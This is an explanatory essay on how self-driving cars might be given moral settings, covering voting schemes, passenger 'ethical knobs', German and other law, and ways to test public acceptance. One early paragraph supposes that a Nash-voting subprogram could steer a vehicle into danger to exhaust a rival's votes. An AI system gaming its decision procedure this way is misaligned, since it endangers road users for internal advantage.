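Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer tactically, since no vehicle depended on their answers. If a regulator announced that answers to the next survey would be used to program real cars, a drivers' association could tell its members to save the passengers every time. Averaging everyone's weights would give those members extra influence, because perfectly consistent answers produce large weights. Using the median weight for each feature would reduce the effect of exaggeration, but it would also ignore sincere strong feelings.

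Stakeholders could manipulate Jiminy's decisions by changing the values they attach to their rules, without changing what they want. In the smart-home example, if the manufacturer attached legality to its privacy rule, perhaps by citing a data protection law, the democratic principle would produce a tie instead of a decision to call the police. An inspector would have to check whether each rule serves the value attached to it.

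Ecoffet and Lehman raise a more troubling possibility for Nash voting, which they did not test. A program voting for one theory might steer the vehicle into situations where the stakes are high for a rival theory, so that the rival's program uses up its votes. On a road, the first program would be creating danger to gain an advantage in later votes.

After a crash, a manufacturer using averaged votes could publish the 23 weights and show the arithmetic, but its only explanation for the weight given to a child's life would be that people had answered that way. With Jiminy, the manufacturer could explain why the vehicle rejected the alternative by naming the argument for it and the argument that defeated it. Nash voting is the hardest to explain, because the program voting for a theory may put its entire voting budget behind a slight preference, so the votes do not show how serious the objection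 was under that theory.

Averaged votes are the most consistent, because each outcome has a fixed score wherever it appears. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their approach can produce intransitive choices across situations, such as A over B in one, B over C in another and C over A in a third. This may be tolerable in a person's life, but a manufacturer would struggle to defend it in court, where lawyers could compare the three crashes. Nash voting could treat even identical crashes differently. If a vehicle's voting budgets carried over between days, it might spare a pedestrian on Monday and hit another in the same position on Tuesday, because the program that would have protected the second pedestrian had already used up its votes.

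## Who chooses the moral setting: passenger, manufacturer or law

Before a vehicle can use Ethical Valence Theory, someone must set the valences and choose a moral profile. Evans and colleagues call these two choices entry points for human control, but do not settle who should make them. The main candidates are the passenger, the company that builds or operates the vehicle, and the state.

### The ethical knob

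In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a knob that lets passengers choose how their vehicle behaves when it cannot avoid killing someone. The simplest version has three settings. An altruistic vehicle always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, an egoistic one always sacrifices other people to save its passengers, and an impartial one minimises deaths. When the passengers are not in danger, the knob has no effect and the vehicle minimises deaths.

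In the altruistic position, four passengers would die to save one pedestrian. A finer version lets the passenger turn the knob to any point between 0 and 1. This number is the weight of each passenger's life, and the weight of anyone else's life is 1 minus that number. For each option, the vehicle calculates:

expected disutility = weight of each life at risk × probability of death × number of people at risk

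At a setting of 0.6, a passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as a pedestrian's. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. The vehicle chooses the lower score, so it swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying is 70% instead, staying on course scores 0.28 and the vehicle hits her, although an impartial vehicle would still swerve. With the original probabilities but four passengers and two pedestrians, swerving scores 1.20 and staying on course scores 0.72, so the vehicle stays on course.

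In Ethical Valence Theory, the knob sets the passengers' valence weight. In the 2020 street simulation, a preference of about 25% for passengers, which means turning the knob from 0.50 to 0.56, could be enough to make the BMW hit the child instead of the wall. A passenger who wanted to favour her family only slightly might not realise that her setting could have this result.

The knob also leaves someone other than the passenger to choose the moral rule. Contissa and colleagues describe a vehicle that can stay on course, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A utilitarian vehicle stays on course because that causes 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1.8. A Rawlsian vehicle swerves because then nobody's risk exceeds 60%. Contissa and colleagues prefer the utilitarian result because someone who did not know which of the four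 people she would be has a 22.5% chance of dying if the vehicle stays on course and 45% if it swerves. Their argument may be right, but a passenger cannot use the knob to accept or reject it.

### Why the passenger might have the right to choose

The legal case for the knob is based on necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to escape a serious and present danger. Contissa and colleagues think a driver who kills pedestrians to save her own life could often use it. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, so a court might not accept the defence. With a knob, the passenger makes the choice to save her own life. Contissa and colleagues think this could protect her from criminal punishment, though she might still have to pay compensation.

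This stretches the defence, which requires a present danger. A passenger who chooses the setting days before a crash is under no more pressure than the programmer was. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, accepts that people may make life-or-death decisions in an emergency that threatens their own lives, but concludes that neither companies nor private individuals may decide how a vehicle is programmed for such crashes.

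The necessity defence also requires the harm to be proportionate to the danger. Contissa and colleagues imagine a passenger who values her life 99 times as much as a stranger's. If swerving has a 2% chance of killing her and staying on course will certainly kill a pedestrian, her vehicle stays on course. They doubt that the defence would cover this, and want legislation or court decisions to limit how selfish a setting can be. A manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal setting would share the liability.

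The philosopher Jason Millar, whom Contissa and colleagues cite, provides a moral argument for the knob. He thinks a technology can act as a moral proxy, carrying out a choice on someone's behalf, and that designers should leave such choices to the user where they reasonably can. In *No Wheel but a Dial* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich found the existing arguments for both passenger settings and mandatory ones unsuccessful, and proposed a form of passenger setting meant to avoid their problems. He has also stressed that a view about how one's own car should drive does not commit one to a view about how the state should regulate everyone's, just as someone can think it wrong to eat meat without wanting to ban it.

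Choosing a car's moral setting is least like a private moral choice when it endangers somebody else. A pedestrian cannot choose the setting, and her autonomy matters too. Autonomy can also mean the freedom to get around, which a driverless taxi gives a blind passenger whether or not she can choose its moral setting. Personal settings suit a privately owned car better than a taxi, because two strangers sharing a ride may want different settings. Someone taking a ten-minute trip also has little reason to study the options, so most rides would probably use the default. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* argues for a hybrid of personal and mandatory settings, in which the law would mandate the defaults.

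### The case for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that personal settings would make everyone less safe. They conclude, in a passage Bracanović quotes in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, that the government should require every vehicle to minimise the harm to everyone affected. Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish, whatever the others do, but if everyone is selfish, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

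In *Autonomous cars*, Pan (2022) summarises an example with three people in two cars, where each person is equally likely to be in either position. If every car minimises deaths, one person dies in a dilemma situation. If every car protects its own passengers, an average of 1.5 people die.

The example can be turned into a payoff table with two further assumptions. One car carries two people and the other carries one, and everyone in one of the cars must die. Chance determines which car's software makes the choice. When the fuller car chooses, both settings kill the person who is alone, so a setting matters only when the car with one person chooses. Your own risk of death is then:

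| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| You minimise deaths | 33% | 67% |
| You protect yourself | 17% | 50% |

Protecting yourself lowers your risk by about 17 percentage points whatever the others do. But if everyone does this, everyone's risk is 50% instead of 33%. The argument does not depend on utilitarianism, because each person considers only their own survival.

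#### Testing the assumptions

The benefit of the mandatory setting depends on the cars carrying unequal numbers of people. If each car carries one person, one person dies under either system. If four out of five dilemma situations were like this, selfish settings would raise the average from 1.0 deaths to 1.1, not to 1.5.

The mandate is also in everyone's interest only if people do not know which position they will be in. A commuter who always drives alone, and always meets a car with two people in it, would certainly die under the mandate but would have a 50% chance of surviving if everyone were selfish. A parent who always drives with a child would be perfectly safe under the mandate. Real people's habits are less extreme, but they know roughly how often they travel alone. Pedestrians can be victims of a selfish setting without ever having one, so their position supports regulation as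 protection from other people's choices, not as a bargain among drivers.

The game also assumes that people care only about themselves. In one poll that Bracanović cites, 64% of participants would even sacrifice a child to save themselves, but the Germans surveyed by Krügel and Uhl accepted extra risk to protect a larger number of strangers. In the example above, a person alone in her car would choose to minimise deaths as long as she valued her own life less than twice as much as each stranger's, which corresponds to any knob position below 0.67. A legal cap at that point would prevent all the extra deaths in this example while still allowing some preference for oneself, but it would not prevent them all when the risks were less equal.

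Gogoll and Müller expect even people with moral settings to switch once they realise that selfish people are taking advantage of them. In the table, however, people gain no more by switching when others are selfish. Other people's selfishness may change what they consider fair, but fairness is a different motive from self-interest.

#### Charging for selfishness

A government could also change passengers' incentives without imposing a setting. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings because they put third parties at greater risk. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being in the two-car dilemma, and society values preventing one expected death at $10 million. The selfish setting is worth about $1.67 a year to her, but it costs other people about $3.33 because two of them die in each case where it saves her. If her premium rose by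 that full cost, she would pay more for the selfish setting than it is worth to her.

On these invented figures, the temptation to defect seems small in money terms. But a rich passenger could easily pay to put her life ahead of a pedestrian's, and many people would find that worse than either a free choice or a mandate.

#### Could vehicles have no setting?

Bracanović rejects both options. He argues that personal settings are selfish, while a mandatory setting takes moral decisions away from individuals and lets the state sacrifice some people for others. He compares a mandatory setting to the philosopher John Harris's imaginary survival lottery, in which a computer picks healthy people to be killed so that their organs can save several patients. Even a utilitarian might reject such a scheme because of the fear it would cause. Bracanović therefore wants vehicles with no programmed rule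 for choosing one human life over another.

The lottery is a good comparison for a vehicle that mounts the pavement and kills someone who was in no danger, but it fits less well when the vehicle is already about to hit one of two people in the road. The objection about using people has a similar limit. It applies to a vehicle that runs into a pedestrian to slow itself down, but not to one that hits her while avoiding a wall, because her being there doesn't help it avoid the wall.

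A vehicle without a moral setting would still respond to a crash situation in some way. Hölzer argues that vehicles should brake by default in these situations rather than take evasive action. This default is simple and avoids comparing people, but it places the remaining risk on whoever is in front of the vehicle. A regulator who requires braking is still choosing a rule, and may have good reasons for it.

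### What companies would choose

Contissa and colleagues expect that if manufacturers set the weights, the market will push them towards protecting passengers, because passengers decide which car to buy or rent. A Mercedes representative once said that the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians. Kirchmair objects that this puts a price on decisions about life and death.

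A driverless taxi company has more mixed incentives. It wants passengers to feel safe, but it also pays for the harm it does to others and needs permission to keep operating. One widely reported death of a child pedestrian could damage its business more than small worries among many passengers. These pressures make extreme favouritism towards passengers less likely, but they encourage the company to avoid scandal rather than to divide risk fairly.

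Companies publish more about results than about the priorities behind them. In 2025, Waymo reported that in 56.7 million miles of driving, its vehicles had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, than human drivers would have had. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. These improvements are large, and the breakdown by road user is useful, but good sensors and fast reactions could produce them under many different moral settings. Even Geisslinger's selfish planner made pedestrians and cyclists much safer than an ordinary planner did.

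Tsipursky wants manufacturers to identify when the usual driving rules may conflict with emergency directions or people's safety, and to show what their vehicles will do in those situations. He also proposes a plain-language "safety contract" with the public. His main concern is ambulances, police officers and blocked lanes, but the same approach would suit moral settings. Regulators could test a vehicle's choices without reading every line of its software.

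### What German law rules out

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing such limits into law. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport minister published rules for automated driving. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved. According to Kirchmair, the commission's members could not agree on a consistent explanation of this rule.

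The commission only advised, but parliament turned part of its advice into law in 2021. Section 1e(2) no. 2 of the Road Traffic Act requires an accident-avoidance system that:

- aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- gives human life the highest priority when it must choose between different legal interests, such as life and property;
- does not weigh people by personal characteristics when some danger to human life is unavoidable.

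Germany's autonomous driving act contains neither a general ban on offsetting lives nor a duty to save the larger number. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, think it plausible that the act follows the ethics commission's opposition to offsetting, but want a clear statement. They also note that the act does not define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a vehicle may count jaywalking against a pedestrian.

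The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's decree *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) adds what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule". When a vehicle can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not give those people's protection lower priority than its occupants'. The decree is still in force, and parliament last amended it in May 2026.

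#### Valences under the German rules

The six-class table of Evans and colleagues clearly fails because it ranks people by age. A ranking by type of road user has a better chance of passing, since a person stops being a pedestrian when she gets into a car but remains the same age. The pedestrian category would have to stay broad, because a separate class for wheelchair users would reintroduce physical constitution as a basis for ranking.

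The ban may also affect claims. An accurate injury model would give a frail 80-year-old a higher expected harm than a young adult in the same crash. If this counts as a distinction based on physical constitution, rule 9 forbids the vehicle from using it, even though its purpose is to measure injury, not to rank people's worth. Section 1e is less clear because it prohibits weighting people but does not explain how to estimate harm.

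Germany's traffic regulations require drivers to take special care near children and older people, for instance by slowing down. A valence that made a vehicle drive more slowly past a school could therefore be lawful in ordinary driving, even though using it to choose between two lives would be unlawful.

#### Profiles under the German rules

In the faster version of the simulated crash, the 2020 risk-averse altruism profile makes the BMW run over the child to protect its own passengers, which the Mercedes rule forbids. With the original valences, the 2020 threshold egoism profile sends the BMW into the wall, which the decree does not prohibit.

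But if designers remove age from the valences, the people in the Citroën no longer rank above those in the BMW. Threshold egoism then protects only the child, who is equally safe whether the BMW swerves left or right. If ties are broken in favor of the BMW's passengers, the BMW drives head-on into the Citroën. Correcting the valences to satisfy section 1e would therefore create a new conflict with the decree.

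| Setting | Rule 9 | Section 1e and the decree |
|---|---|---|
| Six-class table with age | Forbids it | Forbid it when lives are at risk |
| Pedestrians and cyclists ranked above car passengers | Probably allows it | Probably allow it |
| Lower valence for jaywalkers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Saving the larger number | Commission divided | No express ban |
| Risk-averse altruism | Forbids it if the victim counts as uninvolved | Forbid it when it puts passengers' lives first |
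| Knob turned towards the passenger | Forbids it if the victim counts as uninvolved | Forbid it when other people's lives are at risk |

A rule that gives everyone equal weight seems to comply with the decree. But the law does not specify whether such a rule should count cars or people, so in practice a manufacturer would have to choose. Kriebitz and colleagues think the public sector should decide instead.

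It is also unclear whether passengers always count as involved in creating the risk, a question raised in a commentary from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center. If they do, rule 9 would offer them little protection. Yet the commission also held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice herself for others. A vehicle choosing between its passenger and a pedestrian could break one of these principles whichever it protected.

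### Britain, the European Union, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for overall safety. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they make British roads safer. In 2025, when the government brought forward pilot services, it planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

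A standard of this kind excludes reckless vehicles but does little to settle how the remaining risk should be divided. Geisslinger's selfish and combined planners differed mainly in how much harm fell on pedestrians and cyclists, so both could pass a test based on total harm. The safety principles would need to cover harm to each group of road users separately to distinguish between the two planners.

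An expert group for the European Commission published 20 non-binding recommendations in 2020, on subjects from data protection and audits of algorithms to compensation for victims. Two bear directly on valences and profiles. In one, the group asks developers to redress inequalities in vulnerability, for example by having vehicles adapt to pedestrians and cyclists instead of the reverse. This supports a valence based on type of road user. In the other, the group treats behaviour in a dilemma as acceptable if it emerges from the way the vehicle distributes risk all the time. The Munich planner fits that idea better than the 2020 profiles, which apply only once a crash is unavoidable.

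In July 2025, China's science ministry issued ethics guidance for research and development in driving automation, but this guidance is not a traffic law. The government has intervened more directly in advertising. Hölzer reports that after a serious accident, the government told carmakers to stop using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" to advertise driver-assistance systems.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Tsipursky. Earlier that month, it had warned about driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders.

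### Should the setting change at the border?

Public preferences differ between regions, and Geisslinger and colleagues accept that one set of parameters may not suit every society. They want the values to come from a consensus among all road users. Changing the setting at a border would be technically easy, since a vehicle already has to adapt to local speed limits.

Industry has reasons to prefer common rules. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, calls for harmonised operating permits across the EU to make cross-border services possible. Regulators could share a permit without requiring identical moral weights, but they would have to agree on which differences they could tolerate.

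Constitutional law also varies. Most German legal scholars read their constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a ban on offsetting one life against another. Kirchmair argues that the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains no such ban, and that states' duty to protect life may even favour saving the larger number. The Austrian legal scholar Iris Eisenberger disagrees with this reading of Article 2. A Europe-wide rule on whether vehicles may save the larger number would therefore have to settle a legal dispute as well as a moral one.

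Some differences between countries are easier to defend than others. One country might require vehicles to leave cyclists a wider gap and accept slower traffic, much as countries already choose different speed limits. A lower valence for old people is harder to justify, because an old woman is as entitled to protection in Germany as in France. Countries could share a ban on personal features and a cap on favouring passengers, then choose their own weights within those limits. The weights should depend on where the vehicle is driving, not where its owner lives, because the people on the street bear the risk.

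## Using the framework to test social acceptability

Evans and colleagues present Ethical Valence Theory both as a way to choose a vehicle's actions and as "an evaluation tool for the social acceptability" of those actions. A simulation can show that the software selects an action, but testing whether the action is socially acceptable requires evidence from people. Neither the 2020 article nor the 2023 chapter compares the vehicle's decisions with people's judgements of them.

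The theory's valences reflect public opinion, but the public may still not accept the resulting decisions. People who helped rank child pedestrians highest in the six-class table might be appalled when a vehicle following risk-averse altruism runs over a child in a severe crash.

### The study that the project planned

The theory came out of AVEthics, a French research project that planned to test public acceptance. *Ethics in the design of automated vehicles* (Dogan, Chatila and colleagues) describes a plan to build a game, connect it to a driving simulator and try the vehicle's ethical rules on human drivers. The project would then use the game and surveys to find out which rules the public accepts. *Ethics policy for automated vehicles* (Dogan, 2016), the summary for the project's public funder, lists users' judgements as one of three expected outcomes. The project received €149,825 for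 36 months.

The team does not seem to have published those judgements. *Governing Automated Vehicle Behavior*, the EDITE de Paris proposal for de Moura's doctoral thesis, also included a simulator for studying human reactions and a comparison of human and artificial ethics. De Moura and Evans finished their theses in 2021. The 2023 chapter draws on de Moura's thesis for technical details but mentions no comparison with people's judgements, and it leaves calibrating the valence weights for later. A test may exist, but the chapter would have been the natural place to report it.

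Other teams' studies of public acceptance mostly contrast utilitarian and deontological ethics, according to the review *Ethical issues concerning automated vehicles and their implications for transport*. The 2020 profiles do not closely match either theory, so those studies provide little evidence about whether people would accept the profiles.

### How a test could run

The procedure below is a reconstruction, since Evans and colleagues did not publish one. Their framework supplies the parts for the early steps.

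1. Choose traffic scenarios, including everyday manoeuvres as well as crashes, and set some aside for a final check.
2. Run every moral profile on the same scenarios, with the same valences, injury estimates and braking limits.
3. Record each action and the expected harm to each road user.
4. Show the results to people from every affected group and ask whether they would accept a vehicle that behaves this way.
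5. Compare the answers by group before calculating any average.
6. Revise the valences, the profile or the planner, then repeat the test on the scenarios set aside.

Setting some scenarios aside for the test keeps it from being circular. If designers adjust the valences until the vehicle matches people's answers in 20 scenarios, a match in those 20 shows only that the adjustment worked.

Participants should see the vehicle's behavior but not the name of its profile, because "altruism" and "egoism" are misleading labels for severe crashes. They also need to know the risks of the actions the vehicle rejected. Someone who sees only a car hitting a wall cannot tell whether it did so to avoid a child or by mistake.

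Single scenarios will not be enough to test the acceptability of everyday driving, because planners with different priorities, such as Geisslinger's, often choose almost identical paths. Researchers could also summarize how much harm each planner causes each group over a million trips.

Researchers cannot tell from a bad result alone which part of the system to change. If people object when the altruistic vehicle hits the child, the cause could be the severity threshold, the injury estimate or the weak brakes in the simulation. Researchers would have to change one part at a time. They could start by running the same profile with equal valences, which would show how much of the objection depends on the ranking of road users.

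Evans and colleagues also ask what designers should do if acting on public opinion data would threaten civil or human rights. Designers could not revise the vehicle to do whatever people approve of, so they would need to exclude unlawful options before the survey begins. They would also need to repeat the test, because Evans and colleagues expect profiles and valences to change as the law, public attitudes and the number of automated vehicles on the road change.

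#### An invented result

Suppose that 1,000 people, grouped by how they usually travel, judge two profiles. Profile A often passes cyclists with little room, while Profile B more often waits behind them. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Invented answers | Car users (600) | Pedestrians (250) | Cyclists (150) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find Profile A acceptable | 84% | 70% | 30% | 72% |
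| Find Profile B acceptable | 68% | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Strongly reject Profile A | 4% | 8% | 46% | 11% |
| Strongly reject Profile B | 9% | 8% | 12% | 9% |

Profile A leads in average acceptance overall by 4 percentage points, although 70% of cyclists do not find it acceptable. It leads because car users outnumber cyclists by four to one. If each group counted equally, Profile B would lead by 68% to 61%.

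The harm record from step 3 helps interpret the cyclists' answers. If Profile A doubles their expected harm, they are objecting to a real danger. If their expected harm is the same under both profiles, they may be objecting to the fear that a close pass causes, which the harm formula leaves out. That would be a reason to improve the formula rather than dismiss the cyclists' objection.

A survey of the general population might include very few cyclists. If it included only 20, an approval rate of 30% among them would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Researchers should therefore recruit extra people from small groups and give their answers less weight when calculating the overall average.

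### Where to set the pass mark

Both invented profiles would pass if the test required majority approval. This standard is simple and gives everyone one vote, but it lets people who gain from a setting outvote those who bear its risks. For example, a 72% majority is weak support for passing cyclists closely when most of the people who approve rarely cycle.

A regulator could instead fail any profile that too many members of one group strongly reject. With a limit of 25%, Profile A would fail because of the cyclists and Profile B would pass. This protects small groups, but somebody has to decide which groups count. Drivers of large SUVs could also block a fair rule merely because it takes away an advantage they have now.

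Adding groups also makes a profile more likely to fail by chance. Suppose a profile's true rate of strong rejection is 20% in every group, and researchers question 50 people from each. Any one group then has about a 19% chance of exceeding the 25% limit through sampling error. With ten separate groups, the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 87%. The regulator would need larger samples or a rule that a profile fails only when a group's rejection rate clearly exceeds the limit.

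The pass mark could also be agreement after deliberation, in which people from different groups hear the facts, exchange reasons and answer again. Reed Mobility's *Self-driving but guided by people* (2023) combined a survey with workshops, and a test could do the same. Deliberation would suit questions about age, for example, where people's answers change with the wording. A car user might also learn why a close pass is frightening. But workshops are small, and confident speakers or a biased moderator can sway them. Participants also end up knowing more than the public, so their agreement does not show that everyone else will accept the result.

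A sensible rule would start deliberation when one group strongly rejects a profile, without giving that group an automatic veto. In the invented case, the cyclists would have to explain what is wrong with Profile A, and the car users would have to answer them. If the cyclists' objection held up, the regulator would have an argument against Profile A as well as the percentage of cyclists who reject it.

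### Scoring a path by people's reasons

Asking people about every possible manoeuvre would be slow and expensive. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani et al., 2025) replaces part of this work with a formula that scores a vehicle's planned path by how well it fits the reasons of the people affected. The aim is "meaningful human control", which requires that a system respond to the relevant people's reasons and that somebody can be held responsible for what it does.

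Each person's reasons get a score from 0 to 1 at every moment, and the software averages this over the path. It then calculates:

score of a path = balance factor × sum over people of (person's weight × how well the path fits that person's reasons)

The example is again a vehicle behind a cyclist on a road where the markings forbid overtaking. The cyclist rides at 5 km/h, the speed limit is 30 km/h and there is no oncoming traffic. A policymaker wants the vehicle to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants enough space and does not want a car behind her for long. The vehicle can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap.

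With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest. Overtaking with the large gap can score highest if the cyclist gets more weight, as can staying behind if the policymaker does. Because small changes in the weights sometimes change which option scores highest, Suryana and colleagues want designers to state their priorities openly. They do not claim that the vehicle should break the law whenever an illegal path scores highest.

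#### Why the closest pass wins

The cyclist's part of the formula helps explain this result. When the vehicle is one metre closer than the distance she wants, her score for that moment falls to 0.82. When it has stayed within that distance for five seconds longer than she tolerates, the score falls to 0.37.

Suppose the vehicle passes the cyclist one metre too close for two seconds, before her time limit runs out, and then drives away. Her average score over ten seconds is about 0.96. If the vehicle stays close behind her for ten seconds after the limit has run out, her average is at most 0.43. Under this formula, a brief close pass counts as a much smaller burden than a car waiting behind her. Some cyclists may agree, but others would much rather have the car wait. Averaging also hides the worst moment, which may be what a cyclist remembers.

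The policymaker's score has a similar problem. A vehicle one metre over the line still scores 0.82 for that moment, although a police officer might say it has simply broken the law. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge this possible mismatch and call for studies of how people interpret the vehicle's actions.

#### What the balance factor does

The balance factor is supposed to prevent designers from ignoring anyone. It equals 1 when everyone has the same weight and falls as the weights become less equal. Suryana and colleagues report a factor of 0.487 when the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each, but their published formula gives about 0.40. They seem to have left out one division in their calculation.

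A larger problem is that the factor depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four paths' scores by the same number. If that number is positive, the highest-scoring path stays the same. If a designer gives the cyclist a weight of 0.01, all four scores fall, but the driver and policymaker still determine which path scores highest. At a weight of 0, every path scores 0 and the formula cannot rank them. A minimum score for each person would protect the cyclist better, because it would exclude paths that treat her badly.

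A regulator could still use the method to inspect a vehicle by working out which weights would have led to the path it chose, without seeing the company's source code. One choice would fit many sets of weights, but choices in many scenarios would narrow them down.

The formula covers the early steps of an acceptability test, but nobody asked policymakers, drivers or cyclists whether they agreed with the scores. Suryana's later doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), combines expert interviews with studies of people who use partially automated cars and driving-simulator experiments. Recorded driving behaviour captured some aspects of whether a system responded to human reasons, but could not show whether anyone could trace responsibility to a person. A test that relied only on driving data would therefore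 miss part of what people may care about.

### Judging the driver, the act and the result

NC State University (2025) reports a study by another research team in which 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy judged human drivers' decisions in written traffic scenarios. The scenarios involved low-stakes choices, such as driving slightly over the speed limit or failing to stop completely at a stop sign. The participants also completed a questionnaire about their own ethical views.

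The study used the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, in which people judge a decision by the person's character or intentions, the act itself and its outcome. A driver might roll through a stop sign because he is showing off or because his passenger needs a hospital, and he might or might not hit a cyclist. The model separates these features, so researchers can vary one and keep the others the same. In the study, better intentions, obeying the rules and better outcomes each made a decision more acceptable.

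The researchers chose philosophers as the harshest critics they could think of. Utilitarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists, who focus on good character, reached the same conclusions, though the researchers had expected that their answers might differ. In AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, the study's corresponding author, Veljko Dubljević, says this means the findings can be generalised.

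The result supports the conclusion that people who disagree about moral theory can agree about ordinary driving, which is encouraging for any framework that avoids choosing a theory. But the sample cannot show that people without philosophical training would agree, or that cyclists would agree with car users. The study could also have missed small differences, because its 274 participants were divided among three schools, an average of only about 90 in each. The team plans to test broader populations in several languages.

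The model also needs some adaptation for judging automated vehicles. A vehicle has no character or intentions, so people may judge the company behind it. They might forgive a vehicle for crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room, but not if they learned that the company's reason for allowing this was to make trips faster. Researchers testing vehicle behavior would therefore need to tell participants why the designers chose a rule.

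### What acceptance can show about acceptability

Even a well-run survey measures acceptance, not acceptability. Taebi warned against relying on acceptance alone, but regards surveys of acceptance and ethical analyses of acceptability as mostly complementary. An ethical analysis that ignores the people affected may overlook what the risk means to them.

*A Coherentist View on the Relation Between Social Acceptance and Moral Acceptability* (van de Poel, 2016) relates the two through coherentism, the view that a moral judgement gains support by fitting with other judgements, general principles and known facts. Any of these, including the judgement itself, can be revised. Taebi uses a method of this kind, wide reflective equilibrium, to connect acceptance and acceptability for nuclear waste sites shared by several countries.

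In the invented survey, most cyclists reject Profile A. Their judgement fits the plausible principle that nobody should face extra danger merely to save someone else a minute. It would also fit the facts if the harm record showed that close passes injure more cyclists. The cyclists' answers would then be good evidence against the profile, though a vote alone could not prove it wrong.

Suppose that 80% of people approve of a vehicle that leaves less room for older pedestrians. Their approval conflicts with the principle that everyone is entitled to equal protection, and with the fact that older people are more easily hurt. Someone who wants a coherent view would have to give up either the approval or the principle, and has good reason to give up the approval.

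A critic can object that a prejudiced society could make its views coherent by adjusting its principles to fit its prejudices. Considering a wide range of facts and other people's objections makes this harder but does not rule it out, so acceptance can count as evidence without being proof.

People's acceptance of a risk is better evidence that the risk is acceptable when they understand it, bear some of it themselves and could realistically refuse it. A passenger can refuse by not booking a driverless taxi, but a pedestrian crossing in front of one has no realistic way to refuse. A survey of adults also leaves out young children, whose safety may depend on the result.

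### Acceptance on real roads

*More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported in October that Americans may be becoming more open to self-driving cars, though many are not ready to give up driving completely. Waymo's ride counts are already large, but they cover only people who chose to ride, and one person can account for many rides.

These passengers probably book rides because of price, convenience and a sense of safety, not because they approve of a moral profile. Waymo has not given them a set of valences to compare.

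A vehicle's choice in a crash could still matter after a widely reported death. In CNRS News, published by the French national research centre, a Moral Machine researcher argues that the public would very probably be outraged if a vehicle sacrificed a child to avoid risking an adult's life. The researcher expects some outrage even when a vehicle follows respectable ethical criteria, and wants to anticipate such reactions without urging lawmakers to give in to them.

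#### A robotaxi crash in San Francisco

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. This is the best-known robotaxi injury in the United States, and it did not involve a choice between victims.

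Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024, the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

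A human driver caused the initial collision, but Cruise was still blamed for what its vehicle and staff did next. A different valence for pedestrians would not have helped, because the software failed to recognise that a person was trapped under the vehicle. The 2020 profiles would not have captured this danger either, because they evaluate a single step that ends in the first impact. An acceptability test should therefore include what a vehicle does after a crash and what its operator tells the public.

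#### Safety, blame and trust

Dogan and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They distinguish trust in a company's competence from trust in its integrity, meaning its honesty, openness and concern for others. Good results can build trust in competence. But research they review suggests that evidence of competence stops persuading people when they consider an issue morally important. If people think an organisation is biased or dishonest, they may oppose a technology because that organisation supports it.

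Dogan and colleagues also warn that a large safety gain for society does not guarantee acceptance. Someone may refuse a small risk to herself even if the technology would save many strangers, especially if she doubts that its makers share her values.

The evidence suggests that crash choices currently influence acceptance less than safety, blame and trust do. Most riders never see a crash choice, and Cruise's conduct after the collision badly damaged the company. But one company's failure cannot show how much each factor matters, and a regulator's decision does not measure public opinion.

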